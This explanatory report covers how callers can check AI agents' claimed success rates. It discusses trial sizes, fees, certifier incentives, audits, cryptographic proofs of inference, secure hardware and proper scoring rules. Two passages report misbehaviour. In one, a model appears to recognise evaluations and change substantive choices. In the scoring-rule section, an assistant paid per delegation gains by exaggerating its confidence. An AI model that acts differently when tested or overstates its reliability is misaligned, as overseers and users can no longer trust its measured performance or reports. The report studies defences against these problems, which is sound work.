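A trial of 20 tasks is enough to reject most agents with a true success rate of 70%, but not most agents whose rate is close to the one claimed. A score of 17 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 62 to 97%, at 95% confidence. For a score of 85 out of 100, the range is about 76 to 91%.

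The strength of a pass as evidence also depends on who applies. If half the applicants are good agents that succeed on 90% of tasks and the rest succeed on 70%, an agent that passes has an 89% chance of being a good one. If only a tenth of applicants are good, that chance falls to 47%, because more of the agents that pass are weak ones that got lucky.

### Making overclaiming cost more than it gains

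If a trial is free, an agent can keep retaking it, perhaps under different names. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks has a 68% chance of passing the trial at least once in ten attempts. Charging for each attempt can stop these retries.

Suppose a provider would earn $1,000 more if callers took its agent for a 90% agent instead of a 70% one. The provider of a 70% agent has an 11% chance of passing, so it expects to gain $107 from an attempt, while the provider of a true 90% agent expects $867. A $200 fee would deter the first provider but not the second. It would not deter the provider of an 80% agent, even if passing were worth only $500 to that provider, because an attempt would gain it $206 on average. The fee would have to be above $206.

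This is an example of a general condition that Mittal proves. Let g be the gain from passing as a reliable provider, which is $1,000 here. Getting the credential costs a reliable provider c<sub>H</sub> and an unreliable one c<sub>H</sub> + c. Callers can tell the two apart if c<sub>H</sub> ≤ g and c<sub>H</sub> + c > g. If the credential costs reliable providers nothing, this simplifies to c > g, so faking reliability must cost more than it gains. At $200 per attempt, a 90% agent pays an average of $231 before it passes and a 70% agent pays about $1,870, so both conditions hold. Damage to a provider's reputation after a failure also adds to c.

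Mittal also ran a simulation in which providers succeed either 55% or 92% of the time. Without the Trust Layer, callers' success rate fell to 55%, but with c set at 1.5 times g, it stayed near 92%. Since he chose these rates himself and queried no language model, the simulation only illustrates the proof. It doesn't show how large c could be in a real network or whether honest providers would pay for the tests.

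### Different tasks and a different model

A longer trial doesn't help if its tasks don't match the user's work. Suppose an agent gets 95% of short contracts right but only 60% of long ones. It passes a 20-task trial made up of short contracts 98% of the time. For a user whose contracts are half short and half long, it will succeed 77.5% of the time. Adding more short contracts would make the agent more likely to pass, and the pass would be just as misleading.

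The agent may also behave differently if it recognizes that a task is a trial. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic reported that in 43% of its automated behavioral audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. Those audits concerned behavior rather than skill, and cheema complains that Anthropic didn't report how the awareness changed what the model did. A provider that can recognize trial tasks could also send them to a better model than the one its customers get.

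Callers can make it harder for a provider to switch to a weaker model unnoticed by hiding trial tasks among ordinary ones and continuing to send them after the agent has passed. But at one trial task a day, repeating the original 20-task trial takes 20 days. If the provider switched to a model that gets 70% of tasks right, it could triple the caller's error rate for most of that time before the evidence became strong.

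### Who pays the tester

Independent testers can spread the cost of a long trial over many users, but somebody has to pay them. Stahl and Strausz (2017) find an advantage in having the seller pay. If a seller could buy a certificate and hasn't, buyers can infer that it is hiding low quality. When buyers pay, they learn nothing from a missing certificate, and the certifier has an incentive to obstruct market transparency.

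A certifier paid by sellers may tell buyers very little. In *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) found that a certifier with no competitors often profits most by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard, and can still capture much of the gain from trade.

The five assistants with success rates of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% show why. Suppose a certifier charges every provider the same fee, measured in percentage points of the success rate users expect, and users assume that any assistant without a certificate has a 20% success rate. If the certifier publishes exact rates, it can earn at most 120 points, for example by charging the three best providers 40 each. It earns more if it certifies all five and publishes only that they are certified. Users then expect a 60% success rate from a certified assistant, so even the provider of the 20% assistant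 will pay 40 points for a certificate. The certifier earns 200 points, and the certificates don't help users tell the assistants apart.

Lizzeri also showed that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. Suppose a rival offers to publish exact rates for 10 points. The provider of the 100% assistant would net 90 points with the rival, up from 20, so it switches. The providers of the 80%, 60% and 40% assistants also gain by switching, which leaves only the worst assistant with the uninformative certificate.

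Two later models help explain why a certifier may prefer to leave buyers uncertain. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) finds that a profit-maximizing certifier informs only some sellers about their quality. Buyers then can't tell whether a silent seller doesn't know its quality or is hiding it, which is the situation Dye studied. *Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries* finds that a monopoly certifier also gives noisy signals when sellers can choose their products' quality.

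### Evaluators and their access in 2026

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), outside evaluators of AI mostly work with what the public can see or use. That doesn't reveal whether a developer withheld bad results. Developers give some evaluators access to confidential information, usually under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, but they can influence when the evaluation happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes.

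Brundage and colleagues propose audits at four levels of assurance. They regard the lowest level as the best of current practice and say the top two are not yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues want public disclosure of financial ties and standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. The standard contracts matter for Lizzeri's result because certifiers may compete for sellers' fees by being lenient as well as by being informative. The proposal covers safety and security, but the same conflicts of interest arise when a developer pays someone to test what its model can do. Several contributors to the proposal work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain business if companies bought more audits.

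Governments also run evaluations. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines three joint tests by an international network of ten AI safety institutes. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any models.

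An evaluator can control what an evaluation tests without controlling the computers, funding and model access it depends on. In twelve African evaluation projects, evaluators who controlled only what was tested were at most partly independent. Such an evaluator may design an excellent test of contract summaries but be unable to repeat it when the developer releases a new model.

Tests need to be repeated because results can go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding may become misleading within days or weeks, and suggest that it should lapse automatically when its assumptions no longer hold. For that to work, outsiders need a way to tell that the model has changed.

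### Proving which model took the test

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that users currently can't tell whether a routing service has substituted a different model to save money. Cryptography offers one way to check. The developer publishes a commitment, which is a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. It can then attach to each answer a proof that a model with exactly those weights produced it. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the weights.

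South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied cryptographic proof to benchmark scores. The developer proves that the model produced each of its answers to a test, and anyone can check the proofs and calculate the score. A customer can later ask for a proof that an answer she receives came from the same weights.

The proofs were extremely slow in 2024 but are now fast enough for some real models. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) and *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describe two systems from November 2026.

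| | South and colleagues | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | tiny GPT, 250,000 parameters | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Proving time | 2,781 seconds for one token | about 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| Cost compared with running the model | not reported | 72–94 times | 41–50 times |
| Hides the weights | yes | yes | no |

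The two overhead ratios aren't directly comparable, because FlashProve's baseline is ordinary high-speed serving and Sable's is its own special version of the model. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default checks only the one token that follows a given text, while a Sable proof checks the whole reply, including where it stops. But Sable's proofs would leak a secret model's weights after about 20,000 uses, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

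For a one-token multiple-choice test, FlashProve's default is enough. At the speeds in the table, South and colleagues would have needed about 32 days to prove the answers to 1,000 such questions. FlashProve would need less than three hours on one graphics processor (GPU), even with 1,024 tokens per question. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token Sable proof at 6.4 cents, so proving 1,000 longer answers would cost about $64.

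A developer could easily afford this for a benchmark it runs once, but paying dozens of times the normal cost for every customer's request would be much harder. South and colleagues suggest giving customers their answers immediately and proving only those that someone challenges. If a provider substituted a cheaper model for 10% of requests, customers who challenged 30 at random would have a 96% chance of catching at least one substitution.

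Checking only part of the calculation can also save money. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to a model's whole calculation in about 6 milliseconds, then reveals selected parts for checking. An older method that proves the whole calculation took 388 seconds for one run of a model with 7 billion parameters.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) also uses random checks. It covers hidden instructions and reasoning settings, which a provider could alter without changing the model's weights. At the default settings, however, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that share to 10% requires 2,073 checks per reply instead of 315, and the proof then needs about 6.6 times the resources.

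The proof may also apply to a slightly different model from the one a company serves. Ordinary language models use calculations whose rounding varies between machines, so Sable and FlashProve replace them with exact whole-number arithmetic. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely next token as the original 86% of the time. A proven score applies to the whole-number version, so a company that serves the original would have to show that the difference doesn't matter.

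### Running the test in secure hardware

Secure hardware can also link a score to a model. A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The chip signs a statement identifying exactly which software is running there.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran benchmarks in such an environment. The developer loads an encrypted model and the auditor loads encrypted test questions, so neither has to reveal its secrets to the other. The hardware then signs a record that links fingerprints of the model, the test code and the questions to the score. A customer can later use the same kind of signature to confirm that an answer came from the tested model.

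Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They put its cost at 21.7 times that of running the model on a GPU, but that ratio matches their price for an ordinary processor without the secure environment. With the secure environment, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the GPU price of $0.12. They expect a version that runs on secure GPUs to cost about five times as much as running the model normally.

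Compression also affected the result. The compressed model answered 51.4% of MMLU's general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version. A company that tested the uncompressed version but sold the compressed one would overstate what customers get, and doing the reverse would understate it. The signed fingerprints would reveal either mismatch.

Users have to trust the chip's manufacturer, or Amazon in the case of this prototype. Song points out that a flaw in the hardware or its software could undermine the guarantee. Running the test on several companies' hardware would help, though it would also give thieves more chances to steal the model. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that there is no widely used standard format yet for recording what AI agents have done, which makes it harder to compare evidence from different systems.

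Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware show which model took a test and what it answered, but not whether the test resembles a user's work. A provider could use either method to prove a perfect score on short contracts to a customer who has long ones. South and colleagues write that a verified result is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". A developer can also prove ten scores and publish the best three, or train its model on a public test and then prove the inflated score. Encrypting the questions prevents that training as long as the auditor keeps them secret.

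### Paying for accurate confidence

All of these methods verify a success rate over many tasks. An assistant may also state its chance of success on one particular task, and a single outcome can't show whether "60%" was right. A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which a forecaster earns the most, on average, by reporting the chance it really believes. The best-known example is the Brier score, originally devised for weather forecasts. In one version, an assistant that reports a chance r receives

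1 − (r − x)² dollars,

where x is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Suppose its true chance is 60%.

| Reported chance | Payment after a success | Payment after a failure | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $0.84 | $0.64 | $0.76 |
| 80% | $0.96 | $0.36 | $0.72 |
| 90% | $0.99 | $0.19 | $0.67 |
| 100% | $1.00 | $0.00 | $0.60 |

Honest reporting earns the most on average here. If the true chance is p, reporting r instead lowers the average payment by exactly (r − p)², so the penalty is tiny for small exaggerations and grows quickly for large ones.

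Now suppose the assistant also earns a $0.50 fee if the user delegates the task, which she does when it reports at least 80%. For simplicity, assume it attempts the task and is scored either way. On average, an honest report of 60% earns $0.76, while a report of 80% earns $0.72 plus the fee, or $1.22, so the assistant exaggerates.

Larger scoring payments reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. If the user multiplies them by 50, an assistant with a 60% chance of success loses $2 on average by claiming 80%, which is more than the fee. But an assistant with a 75% chance loses only $0.125 on average by claiming 80%, so it still exaggerates, as does every assistant with a chance between 70% and 80%. In practice, there is often no outcome to score unless the user delegates the task. An honest low report then earns nothing, which increases the incentive to exaggerate.

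The user can remove the conflict by making the fee depend on the result. If the assistant earns $1 for each success and pays $4 for each failure, it breaks even at an 80% success rate and has no reason to seek tasks it expects to complete less often than that. Alternatively, the user could buy the forecast from someone who earns no fee from delegation. Neither arrangement immediately corrects sincere overconfidence.

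### The methods compared

| Method | What it checks | Who bears the cost | What a provider can still inflate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim with evidence and an expiry date | whether others can reproduce the stated result | the provider, and anyone who repeats the test | success on tasks outside the chosen benchmark |
| Trial tasks | success on a sample of tasks the caller chooses | the caller, or the provider if there is a fee | success on other tasks, or after a change of model |
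| Independent test | performance under the tester's conditions | the provider, users or a government | anything outside the agreed scope, or the result itself if the tester is lenient |
| Cryptographic proof | whether the committed model produced the answers | the provider, at 41 to 94 times the normal running cost in the 2026 prototypes | how relevant the test is, and how typical the published scores are |
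| Secure hardware | whether a particular model got a particular score | the provider or auditor, at about 48 times the normal cost in the 2025 prototype | the same as with cryptographic proof, plus the score itself if the hardware is compromised |
| Proper scoring rule | how well stated confidence matches results over many tasks | whoever funds the payments | confidence, whenever the fee it wins exceeds the loss in score |
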